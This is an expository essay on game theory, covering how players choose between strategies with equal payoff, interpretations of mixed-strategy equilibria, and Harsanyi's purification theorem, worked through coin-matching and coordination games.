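# How a rational player chooses between strategies with equal payoff

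## What does it mean for two strategies to have equal payoff?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on the choices of others. It assumes that a rational player picks a strategy whose expected payoff is at least as high as that of any other strategy open to her. Often several strategies tie for the highest expected payoff, and the assumption doesn't explain which one she will pick. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proposed that her choice is determined by something about her that the payoff table leaves out. Other theorists have looked to stricter standards of rationality, or to the chance that somebody makes a mistake.

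### Players, strategies and payoffs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article formally defines a game as two or more players, each with a set of pure strategies and a payoff function. A pure strategy is a plan for every point at which the player might have to move. The strategies the players pick together determine the outcome, and each player's payoff function assigns a number to that outcome.

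Matching pennies is the usual small example. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Payoffs represent how much a player wants an outcome, which need not match the money she receives. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, explains them using lotteries. Suppose a player prefers outcome a to b and b to c, and is indifferent between getting b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. If a has payoff 3 and c has payoff 1, then b must have payoff 2. With payoffs assigned this way, the player prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has a higher expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Equal payoff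 therefore means that the player is indifferent between the two gambles. Equal average winnings do not guarantee indifference. A hundred dollars for certain and a one-in-ten chance of a thousand have the same average value in dollars, but a person who dislikes risk will take the hundred.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what she expects the others to do. Two or more of her strategies tie when they give her the same expected payoff, and the ties that matter here are mostly between best replies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over her pure strategies, such as tossing the coin in matching pennies instead of choosing a side. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the two players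 show, one of them would gain by switching. Its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with each player showing heads half the time. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

### Why maximising payoff cannot break a tie

Let q be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1's expected payoff from heads is then q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, and her expected payoff from tails is 1 − 2q. If she shows heads with probability p, she expects

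p(2q − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − 2q).

For a fixed q, her expected payoff is a straight line in p. When q is above one half, the line slopes up and she does best by always showing heads. When q is below one half, it slopes down and she does best by always showing tails. When q is exactly one half, the line is flat at zero, so every value of p is a best reply.

The same reasoning covers any finite game. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected payoffs of its pure strategies, weighted by the probability of playing each one. An average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term only if every term with positive weight is just as large. A mixed strategy is therefore a best reply if and only if every pure strategy it uses with positive probability is also a best reply. Nachbar (2023) calls this result the Randomization Theorem in *Game Theory Basics I*.

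When two pure strategies have equal payoff, the infinitely many mixtures of them therefore have that payoff too. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is no better than tossing a biased coin or picking one without a coin. So a strategy that mixes two or more pure strategies is never the only best reply. As Osborne observes, a player in a mixed equilibrium has no reason to avoid her equilibrium strategy or any other strategy that is just as good.

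### Four kinds of tie

Two strategies can have equal payoffs whatever the other players do, or the tie can be one that even the slightest change in their behaviour would break. The choice between tied strategies may matter to nobody, or it may matter a great deal to someone other than the chooser.

Two strategies of one player are clones if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do. Nachbar builds a pair into Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. With smaller payoffs than his, the table looks like this:

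| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **B′** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Neither player's payoff depends on whether player 1 picks B or B′. Nachbar suggests deleting the duplicate, B′, analysing the smaller table and then restoring B′. If player 1 chooses B in that analysis, player 1 can play B, B′ or any mixture of them in the original game.

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, turn this attitude into an axiom. A player can shift probability between clones in any way, and deleting a clone changes nothing else. A second axiom requires a player to give some probability to a strategy that beats all their others in every case. A third requires that if players would use the same strategies in each of two games, they also use them when a coin toss after they choose decides which game they are in. Nash equilibrium is the only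 general method of solving games that satisfies all three axioms, so every theory that admits only some of the Nash equilibria violates at least one. A theory that always favours a particular clone violates the first. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, aim to narrow down the equilibria, but they also require that adding a strategically irrelevant strategy leave a game's solutions unchanged.

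Other strategies are equal for the chooser but not for anyone else:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 gets 3 in the left column and 1 in the right, whichever row she picks. Her own payoffs therefore give her no reason to prefer Top or Bottom, whatever she believes about player 2. Player 2 does better under Top in both columns, so player 2 cares how player 1 breaks the tie.

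The tie in matching pennies is more delicate, because it exists against one particular mixture and no other. Player 1's expected payoffs change as follows with the probability that player 2 shows heads:

| | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

A small error in her estimate of player 2 is enough to break the tie in favor of either strategy. A tie doesn't have to include all of a player's strategies or occur in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, if an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, then rock and scissors each have an expected payoff of 1/6, while paper has −1/3.

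Finally, two strategies can be equal on the expected course of play and unequal if someone errs. Nachbar gives a game between a firm that may enter a market (the rows) and a monopolist already in it (the columns), who can accept the newcomer or start a price war:

| | Accept | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 15, 15 | −1, −1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 35 | 0, 35 |

If the newcomer stays out, the monopolist gets 35 whatever he had planned to do, so Accept and Fight are tied for him when he is certain she will stay out. Staying out is a best reply for her as long as she thinks the probability of Accept is 1/16 or less, so the two can be in equilibrium with the monopolist planning to fight. But if she enters by mistake, he loses 16 by fighting. Unlike the tie in matching pennies, this tie can only break in favour of one strategy, because any chance of entry makes Accept better. Fight is a weakly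 dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and is worse in at least one case.

### Whether anything is left to care about

Most game theorists would not let us add a motive to one of these tables, such as player 1's kindness or a superstition about tails. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, count it among the field's most important methodological principles that the payoffs already include everything that may affect a player's choice, apart from her beliefs. If player 1 cared about player 2's welfare, the two 3s in the left column above would be the wrong numbers. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom they discuss, separates modelling a game from analysing it. The theorist includes the players' motives when she writes the table, and she may not add new ones once she starts to solve it. On this view, a true tie means that nothing the player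 cares about favours either option, and it is a confusion to ask which one she has more reason to take.

Harsanyi himself acknowledged in 1966 that if payoffs cover all motives by definition, the theory is purely formal and has no empirical content until someone adds specific assumptions about what people want. The payoff tables used in practice also rarely cover all motives. Economists commonly enter each player's money prize as her payoff, which Nachbar notes leaves out altruism, envy, aversion to risk, and any interest in how the players played the game. Two strategies may therefore tie in such a table even though the player prefers one of them. An experiment cannot easily reveal that preference, because the experimenter controls the prizes but cannot observe how much the subjects value them.

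Even for a complete table, the objection rules out only a further reason for taking one option. It doesn't establish what causes the player to take it. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen mention one possible cause, the economist Thomas Schelling's focal points, which are options that stand out because of their names or the players' shared past. Such salience can help people coordinate, although by definition it doesn't change the payoffs.

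### Why theorists assume ties away

Many theorems avoid the problem by assuming that payoffs differ, on the grounds that exact ties are negligibly rare among all possible payoffs. A game with two players and two strategies each has eight payoffs, so it can be treated as a point in eight-dimensional space. The points where two given payoffs are equal form a slice with no volume, and eight payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of landing in it. Theorists call a property generic if it holds everywhere outside such a negligible set. For example, Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that games generically have a finite and odd number of equilibria.

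Nachbar uses a very small game to show the effect of assuming that there are no ties. Player 1 has only one strategy. Player 2 gets ε from going left and nothing from going right. For any positive ε, however small, the only equilibrium has Player 2 going left. At ε = 0, everything Player 2 might do is an equilibrium, including every mixture of left and right. The assumption also matters in games where players take turns and see each other's moves. Without ties, working back from the last move gives a single solution. With ties, this procedure needs an extra rule, which Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen state as "make an arbitrary selection".

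But ties still occur in mixed equilibria, however irregular the payoffs. Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1's payoff when both coins show heads rises from 1 to 1.1. If player 2 shows heads and tails equally often, player 1 now strictly prefers heads. In the equilibrium of the altered game, player 2 shows heads with probability 20/41, or about 0.488, which makes player 1's payoffs from heads and tails equal again. The tie comes from player 2's equilibrium probabilities, which change with the payoffs, so it doesn't require a coincidence among the payoffs themselves.

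The other source of ties is the game tree, the diagram theorists use for games with moves in sequence. In the market game, staying out ends play, so both cells in that row describe the same ending. If the payoffs for that ending change, both cells change alike and the monopolist's tie remains. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, call such ties fundamental, as opposed to coincidental ties, where different endings happen to have the same payoffs. In their example, player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 can again. A strategy has to cover every possible move, so player 1 has four strategies, including "stop now, and stop later" and "stop now, and continue later". Play never reaches the later move under either, so the two are clones under any payoffs. The full table has eight cells, but the game has only four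 endings.

For this reason, theorists who work with trees usually apply the no-ties assumption to the endings rather than to the cells of the table. Govindan and Wilson still state their main result for generic game trees. In models of learning and evolution, *generic* can also describe how play changes over time, meaning that a slight change to the game leaves the overall pattern intact. *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* states that the dynamics are almost always generic for games in table form but in general not for games in tree form.

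### Indifference and unsettled preference

If a person is indifferent between two options, adding any sum of money to either one, however small, should make her choose it. Someone torn between two careers may also find neither better, but a small bonus may not settle her choice. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this test in 1954 to tell indifference from strict preference, as Danan recounts in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*. If she strictly prefers one option, a small enough bonus on the other will not change her choice. It is hard to tell the two apart just by watching her choose, because an indifferent person may happen to take the same option every time. Danan proves that, given suitable continuity assumptions, an observer can use small changes of this kind to work out her preferences even then.

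The test also distinguishes indifference from indecision. Suppose a person is indifferent between careers a and b, and prefers a with an extra ten dollars to a alone. Consistency then requires her to prefer a with the ten dollars to b. But most people who are torn between two careers would be just as torn if one came with an extra ten dollars. Their indecision is therefore the lack of a settled ranking, not indifference. Standard game theory cannot assign payoffs to such people, because payoffs presuppose that, for any two outcomes, a player either ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.

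The bonus must be large enough to notice. In 1956, Duncan Luce imagined two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar. A drinker who likes sugar cannot taste the difference, so her failure to pick the sweeter cup is not evidence that her preference is unsettled.

Suppose we apply the test to matching pennies by adding 0.1 to player 1's payoff whenever she shows heads, while player 2 keeps mixing evenly. She now expects 0.1 from heads and 0 from tails, so heads is her only best reply. This shows that she was indifferent rather than undecided before the bonus. If player 2 knows about the bonus, however, his equilibrium probability of showing heads falls to 0.475, which makes her two expected payoffs equal again.

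## Why would a player mix in the proportions an equilibrium requires?

The bonus for showing heads went to player 1, yet the equilibrium probability that moved was player 2's. Hers stayed at one half. A bigger change makes it easier to see why. Suppose player 1 gets 5 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, while player 2's payoffs stay as they were:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 5, −1 | −1, 1 |
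| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

As before, p and q are the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 show heads. Player 1 expects 5q − (1 − q), or 6q − 1, from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal when q is 1/4, and she then expects 1/2 from either side. Player 2 expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, which are equal when p is 1/2. So in the only equilibrium, player 2 shows heads a quarter of the time and player 1 shows heads half the time, as she did when her payoff from matching on heads was 1 instead of 5.

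Player 1's payoffs do not appear in the equation for p because her probabilities have to make player 2 indifferent, which depends only on his payoffs. His probabilities likewise depend only on her payoffs. If player 2 had to pay the extra money himself, losing 5 when both coins show heads, the probability p that player 1 shows heads would fall to 1/4, even though heads can win her the most.

### No reason to keep to the proportions

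Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to show heads a quarter of the time. She gets 1/2 on average whether she mixes evenly or always shows heads. But if player 2 comes to expect heads from her every time, he will always show tails, which breaks the equilibrium. The equilibrium holds only if both players use exact probabilities, and their own payoffs give them no reason to do so. Van Damme (2002) writes in *Strategic Equilibrium* that a player randomises only to keep the others in equilibrium, and then asks why she would want to do that.

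Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen point out that if tossing a coin takes any time or attention, a player would rather play a pure strategy. Matching pennies would then have no equilibrium.

### Randomising on purpose

On the oldest reading, a mixed strategy is a deliberate decision to use a random device. People do sometimes make themselves unpredictable, and the standard example is bluffing in poker. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, used poker as one of his cases when he argued that the conventional meaning of "strategy" does not fit the way theorists use the word. A player who always bluffs soon becomes predictable, and her opponents exploit her. As Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain his point, she is therefore not indifferent between always bluffing and bluffing now and then, whereas in a mixed equilibrium she would be indifferent.

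Osborne and Rubinstein make a similar objection about tax audits in their lecture notes. A tax authority picks taxpayers at random, but it cares how often it audits and wants taxpayers to know the rate. In the game above, suppose player 1 could announce p before player 2 chose, and he believed her. At p = 0.49 he does best by showing heads, and her expected payoff is 1.94, nearly four times what she gets in equilibrium. She now strictly prefers some mixtures to others, but only because her announcement influences player 2. She has no such influence if they choose at the same time.

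In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2020) replies on behalf of the poker players. They rarely stop after one hand, and some face the same opponents for decades. A model of a single hand leaves out the opponents' chance to learn, and an equilibrium mixture can stand in for it. The professional Annie Duke found that whenever she changed her play against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well, he adapted faster than she did. She decided instead to minimise the most she could lose, and beat him. A player therefore has a good reason to mix against somebody who is trying to learn her habits. Rubinstein's point still holds, though, because this reason does not come from the payoffs of the single hand.

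Even a player who wants to be unpredictable may not need to flip a coin. Zollman describes a small poker game from a 1949 paper by the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell. Each player puts in $1. The bettor gets a hidden card, a random number between 0 and 1, and her opponent's card lies face up. She can bet $2 or check (bet nothing). If she bets, he can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose his dollar. The higher card wins.

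Suppose the opponent's card is 0.6. In equilibrium, the bettor always bets when her card is higher and bluffs a third of the time when it is lower. One bet in three is then a bluff, and the opponent expects to lose $1 whether he calls or folds. But she can get the same effect by always bluffing with a card below 0.2 and always checking with one between 0.2 and 0.6. Her opponent cannot see the card, so he faces the same odds. Bellman and Blackwell concluded that the random deal makes a further random device unnecessary.

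Their trick removes the coin, but bluffing and checking still have equal payoffs. In equilibrium the opponent calls half the time, so with any losing card the bettor expects to lose $1 whether she bluffs or checks. Her payoffs give her no reason to stop bluffing at 0.2 rather than 0.3. The trick also fails in some versions of poker. In the model that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to found the theory of bluffing, players with weak hands bluff without randomising, but Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this equilibrium disappears once the bettor can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's replacement equilibrium, players with weak hands do randomise.

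### The risk of being found out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of mixing as concealment. Take ordinary matching pennies, and suppose player 1 thinks there is a probability t that player 2 has discovered p. If he has, he picks the better side for himself, and she expects −|2p − 1|. If he hasn't, he shows heads half the time and she expects 0. Overall she expects

−t|2p − 1|,

which is highest when p is one half and lower everywhere else. Even a one per cent risk of discovery gives her a strict reason to mix, and to mix in the equilibrium proportions.

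The same thing happens in the game where matching on heads pays her 5, although there she would be glad for player 2 to learn p. If he knows p, he shows heads when p is below one half, and she does better as p approaches one half. Above one half, he switches to tails and she starts to lose. So if there is any chance that he will learn p, she wants it to be just under one half. His payoffs matter to her because they determine the value of p at which his reply changes.

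Reny and Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines concealment with Harsanyi's idea that a mixture describes what the other players don't know. In its general model for two players, each has a private estimate of the probability that the other has found out his mixed strategy. For almost every game, Reny and Robson can approximate any regular equilibrium (roughly, one that shifts only a little when the payoffs do) of the original game by an equilibrium of the model in which each player, for nearly every estimate he might have, strictly prefers what he does.

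The argument works only if the opponent can learn the probabilities without learning how the coin landed. Zollman notes that randomising doesn't help a poker player whose face gives away her bluffs. He also observes that the benefit comes entirely from the opponent's uncertainty. A player who could pick one side and still keep her opponent guessing would do just as well without the coin.

### Why not play safe?

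In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, meaning that it maximizes the expected payoff a player can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. In other games an equilibrium strategy can fail to be maximin, and then the case for playing it looks weaker.

The game with the payoff of 5 is one of these. If player 2 always shows heads, player 1 expects 6p − 1, and if he always shows tails, she expects 1 − 2p. The lower of these is as high as possible when p is 1/4, where both are 1/2. So by showing heads a quarter of the time, she guarantees herself the same expected payoff that she gets in equilibrium. Her two strategies compare as follows for different values of q:

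| | q = 0 | q = 1/4 | q = 1/2 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium strategy, p = 1/2** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Maximin strategy, p = 1/4** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Player 2 is in the same position. His equilibrium payoff is 0, and he can guarantee 0 by showing heads half the time. According to *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026), Harsanyi called games like this unprofitable and defended the maximin strategy as the rational choice in them. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler also leaned towards maximin in such games. Their *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972) casts doubt on the usual advice even for some zero-sum games. By 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

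This is a strong argument against the equilibrium strategy but a weaker one for the safe strategy. If both players play safe, player 2 shows heads half the time, and player 1 could get 2 instead of 1/2 by always showing heads. Player 2, facing a p of 1/4, could also raise his payoff from 0 to 1/2. So if each player expects the other to play safe, neither should play safe. The equilibrium strategies at least give neither player a reason to switch.

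Uncertainty alone also doesn't favour playing safe. If player 1 isn't sure what q is but her average estimate is 1/4, both strategies still have an expected payoff of 1/2. The payoffs already include any dislike of risk. To prefer the safe strategy, she must either suspect that player 2 shows heads less than 1/4 of the time or be unwilling to put a probability on it at all. If she won't put a probability on it, she is no longer maximising expected payoff, which is the standard that made the strategies tie.

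Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that in some games both players get strictly more when both use maximin than they would in any Nash equilibrium, and that this remains true after small changes in the payoffs. Such robust cases exist only if both players have at least two strategies and one of them has at least three, which rules out the coin games here. Maximin is also less demanding, because a player can work it out from her own payoffs alone. But the comparison is between people who follow fixed rules, and it doesn't remove the temptation to depart from maximin once a player expects the other to use it.

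### Proportions in a population

Perhaps nobody needs to choose the proportions. Suppose player 1 and player 2 are each drawn at random from a separate large population. In the first population, half always show heads and half always show tails. In the second, a quarter always show heads and the rest always show tails. Everyone follows a pure strategy, yet each player faces the equilibrium probabilities. Osborne treats this as equivalent to a steady state in which every individual randomises, since the probability of each choice is the same in any one meeting.

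This interpretation fits animals and anonymous markets better than two particular people who meet once. It also doesn't explain what keeps the proportions stable. Everybody is indifferent, so nobody loses by switching strategies, and enough switches would change the proportions. Osborne and Rubinstein therefore ask for an account of the evolutionary forces that hold a population at its equilibrium.

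They give an example in which those forces fail. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors earn a small amount, say 0.3, when they make the same move. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each move a third of the time and expects 0.1. Suppose a few mutants then appear who always play rock. Against the rest of the population they also expect 0.1, because all three moves have the same expected payoff at equilibrium. When two mutants meet, however, each gets 0.3, while an ordinary member who meets a mutant still expects only 0.1. The mutants therefore do slightly better overall and spread.

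### Proportions as beliefs

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) do without randomisation. Each player picks a definite action, and the mixture represents the other player's uncertainty about which one. The paper calls these probabilities conjectures. In the game above, the one half is player 2's conjecture about player 1, so it is less strange that the number depends on player 2's payoffs and not on player 1's.

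By their theorem for two players, the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both know the payoffs, each knows that the other is rational, and each knows the other's conjecture. Knowing something here means giving it probability 1.

The proof is easy to follow in the coin game. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 might show either side. She knows that he is rational, so both sides must be best replies to his conjecture about her, which is possible only if he thinks she will show heads with probability exactly 1/2. He therefore thinks that she might show either side, and the same reasoning puts her conjecture about him at 1/4. She couldn't have been certain of one side. If she were certain that he would show heads, for example, she would show heads, he would know it, and he would show tails, contrary to her conjecture.

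Earlier writers, including Aumann, had linked equilibrium to common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem for two players doesn't require common knowledge. For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger require common knowledge of the conjectures and a common prior, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs.

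In one of their examples, two people play matching pennies while a third, Matt, either takes a safe payoff of 2 or bets that the coins will match, for a payoff of 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. Everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. But Matt's information leads him to think that the coins will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. In a Nash equilibrium the players mix independently, so the coins match half the time and the bet is worth only 1.5. Everyone is rational, they have a common prior, and each knows the others' conjectures, but these conjectures are not common knowledge, and the beliefs do not form an equilibrium.

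It is unclear how often anyone would know another person's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, though they don't want to make too much of it. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* concludes that this kind of justification for Nash equilibrium is unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

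Another weakness of the belief reading is that it predicts little. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it implies only that each player uses some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. In the coin game, heads and tails are both best replies for each player, so the belief reading rules out nothing they might do. Aumann and Brandenburger accept that their account is descriptive: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what."

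### What decides which side she shows

If player 1 shows a definite side, something must determine which one. Osborne and Rubinstein consider the possibility that her choice depends on some private detail that doesn't affect her payoffs, such as her mood. Player 2 can't observe this detail, so her choice looks to him like the result of a coin toss.

Critics object to the idea that hidden, irrelevant details determine which strategy a player chooses. People usually give reasons for their deliberate choices, and an irrelevant detail isn't a reason. The resulting behaviour would also be fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could alter how often he makes each decision, and his rivals would have to revise their beliefs. Economists who apply mixed equilibria also rarely say what the hidden details are, or check that they vary enough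 to produce the required probabilities.

Poker writers partly answer the point about reasons. Zollman reports that they advise players to base decisions on details such as how long they have been at the table or how much money an opponent has. A player has a reason to do this if her opponents are trying to learn her strategy and don't know which details she is using. But this doesn't give her a reason to bluff a third of the time rather than half. Harsanyi's theory goes further because the hidden detail slightly changes the player's own payoffs, which gives her a reason to prefer one strategy. The theory also works for many distributions of those details, so the theorist doesn't need to know the exact one.

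## What did Harsanyi say decides the choice?

Harsanyi worried that a player has no reason to keep to her mixed equilibrium strategy, because other strategies would give her the same payoff. At the Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he called such equilibria "potentially unstable" and recalled the remedy he had proposed in 1973.

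Harsanyi assumed that each player knows her own payoffs exactly but is slightly unsure of everyone else's. He represented this uncertainty by adding small random amounts to the payoffs in the original table, and called the result a disturbed game. Each player learns only her own random amounts before she moves. Once she counts them, strategies that tie in the original table almost never tie for her, so she takes the one she prefers. The other players don't know her amounts, so they can only assign probabilities to what she will do. In the 1973 paper, Harsanyi wrote that players may "make no deliberate effort" to match the equilibrium probabilities, but the "random fluctuations in their payoffs" bring them close to those probabilities anyway.

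### A worked example

Two players want to make the same choice, and both would rather it were A:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 chooses B with probability π₂, player 1 expects 2(1 − π₂) from A and π₂ from B. These are equal when π₂ is 2/3. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which each player chooses B with probability 2/3. It also has one in which both choose A and one in which both choose B.

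Now suppose player 1 gets an extra payoff of εη whenever she chooses A. Both players know ε, a small positive number that sets the size of the disturbance. Only player 1 knows η, which measures her inclination towards A and is negative if she leans towards B. Player 2 has an inclination of his own, drawn independently from the same distribution. Let F(z) be the probability that an inclination is below z.

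Player 1's expected payoff from A now exceeds her expected payoff from B by

2(1 − π₂) + εη − π₂ = 2 − 3π₂ + εη.

She chooses A if η is at least (3π₂ − 2)/ε and B if it is lower. Her probability of choosing B, π₁, is the probability that η falls below this cut-off, so the cut-off equals F⁻¹(π₁), and

εF⁻¹(π₁) = 3π₂ − 2.

The same equation holds for player 2 with the subscripts exchanged. If both players use the same cut-off, they choose B with the same probability π, and

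εF⁻¹(π) = 3π − 2.

Suppose that η is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Then F⁻¹(π) is 2π − 1, and solving the equation gives

π = (2 − ε)/(3 − 2ε).

| Size of disturbance, ε | Probability of B | Inclination needed to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.357 |
| 0.01 | 0.668 | 0.336 |
| approaching 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

When ε is 0.1, a player whose η is 0.5 expects 0.693 from A and 0.679 from B, so she chooses A. A player whose η is 0 expects only 0.643 from A, so she chooses B. Both have strict preferences and neither randomizes, but an opponent who cannot see η faces almost exactly the probabilities of the original mixed equilibrium.

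The disturbance does not determine which of the three equilibria is played. If player 1 is sure that player 2 will choose A, A is better for her by 2 + εη, which is positive for every η in the range. Both players choosing A therefore remains an equilibrium, as does both choosing B.

### Who chooses A, and how many do

The result doesn't depend on the inclinations favouring A and B equally often, as they do in this example. Suppose instead that η is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that every player leans towards A. The equation becomes επ = 3π − 2, so π = 2/(3 − ε), or about 0.690 when ε is 0.1. More than two thirds of players choose B, even though they all lean towards A. If the probability of B were as low as 0.66, A would be better for every player, and none would choose B.

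The private inclinations thus determine which players choose A, while the original payoffs almost completely determine how many do. The same is true in the coin game in which player 1 gets 5 when both coins show heads. If each player also gets a private payoff for showing heads, equal to 0.1 times a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1, the game has only one equilibrium. Player 1 shows heads if her number is above about −0.025, and player 2 shows heads if his is above about 0.499. Their probabilities of heads are 0.512 and 0.250, against 1/2 and 1/4 in the original game. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, and player 1 shows heads slightly more than half the time, so player 2 shows tails unless he leans strongly towards heads, and neither player is trying to keep the other indifferent.

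This mechanism requires the players to have very accurate beliefs, because a tiny private inclination can decide a player's choice only if her estimate of her opponent is almost exactly right. In the coordination game with ε at 0.1, the private extra is worth at most 0.1 in either direction. An error of one percentage point in player 1's estimate of the probability that player 2 chooses B changes her comparison between A and B by 0.03. If she puts that probability at 0.63, she chooses A whatever her inclination, and if she puts it at 0.71, she always chooses B. With ε at 0.01, the margin for error is a tenth as large.

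Harsanyi claimed "full stability" for most mixed equilibria, meaning that a player who switches strategy loses by it. But play does not necessarily return to the equilibrium after a disturbance. If player 2's probability of choosing B rises from 0.679 to 0.689, player 1's best reply is to choose B with probability 0.829, and player 2's best reply to that is to choose B every time. The economist McLennan notes that economists generally reject the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes, another coordination game, because they think it is unstable in this sense. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) use Harsanyi's disturbed games to study a separate question, whether players who learn from experience would ever reach a mixed equilibrium.

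### The purification theorem

Economists call the general result the purification theorem. *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) proves it under weaker technical conditions than Harsanyi's. The game has finitely many players and strategies, and each player privately learns a random amount to add to her payoff from each possible outcome. These amounts are independent between players. Whatever mixtures the others use, the probability that two of her strategies give her exactly the same expected payoff must be zero.

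The theorem has two parts. First, players in the disturbed game almost always have a single best reply, so its equilibria are in effect pure. A pure strategy here is a rule that gives one action for each set of private amounts a player might have, like the cut-off in the example. Second, if an equilibrium of the original game is regular, then once the random amounts are small enough, the disturbed game has a pure equilibrium that gives every outcome a probability as close as we like to its original one. This is true no matter how the random amounts shrink towards zero.

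An equilibrium is regular if the equations that describe it have a non-zero Jacobian determinant there, which means roughly that the equations respond to every small change in the players' strategies. If the equations themselves change slightly, they still have a solution nearby. In the coordination game, the mixed equilibrium solves 3π − 2 = 0. The left side crosses zero with a slope of 3, so a small change to the equation moves the crossing but can't remove it. If a curve only touched zero without crossing it, a small change could remove the solution.

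Harsanyi noted that every equilibrium is regular in all but a negligible set of finite games. Wilson's theorem on the number of equilibria also holds for all but a negligible set. In *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, Harsanyi gave a new proof of that theorem and showed that the exceptions to it form a closed set, so a game outside the set stays outside after any small enough change.

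The coordination game also shows why the theorem is true. If player 2 chooses B with probability 2/3 − δ, for any small positive δ, player 1's cut-off is −3δ/ε. This falls without limit as ε shrinks, so she almost never chooses B. If he chooses B with probability 2/3 + δ, her cut-off rises without limit and she almost always chooses B. So as his probability rises from 2/3 − δ to 2/3 + δ, hers starts below his and ends above it. Her probability changes continuously, so the two must be equal somewhere in between, which gives an equilibrium within δ of 2/3. The argument works for any continuous F.

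The proof for a general game uses the same idea. Without the random amounts, a player may have several best replies, and a tiny change in her opponents' behaviour can make her jump from one strategy to another. Adding the random amounts makes her probabilities change continuously with theirs. The disturbed game is in equilibrium when the players' responses match the strategies they are responding to. The crossing guaranteed such a point in the coordination game. For general games, regularity guarantees that one exists close to the original equilibrium.

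### Games the theorem leaves out

Some of the exceptional games have very simple ties. In an earlier table, player 1 gets 3 if player 2 chooses Left and 1 if he chooses Right, whether she plays Top or Bottom. Player 2 prefers Left only if he thinks the probability of Top is above 2/3. Suppose player 1 has a tiny private inclination towards one of her rows. If it is equally likely to favour either row, she plays Top half the time, so player 2 chooses Right and she gets 1. If it favours Top four times in five, he chooses Left and she gets 3. This holds however small the inclination is. In this game, her inclinations determine how often she plays Top as well as when, because the payoffs in the table don't restrict how often she plays it.

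Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, objects to small perturbations. Even when a player doesn't care which option she takes, her choice can change what the others do, and their reactions can greatly reduce her payoff. She therefore has to consider how they expect her to break the tie, and a negligible random preference is a poor guide to their expectations. Megiddo would look to the other players' payoffs instead.

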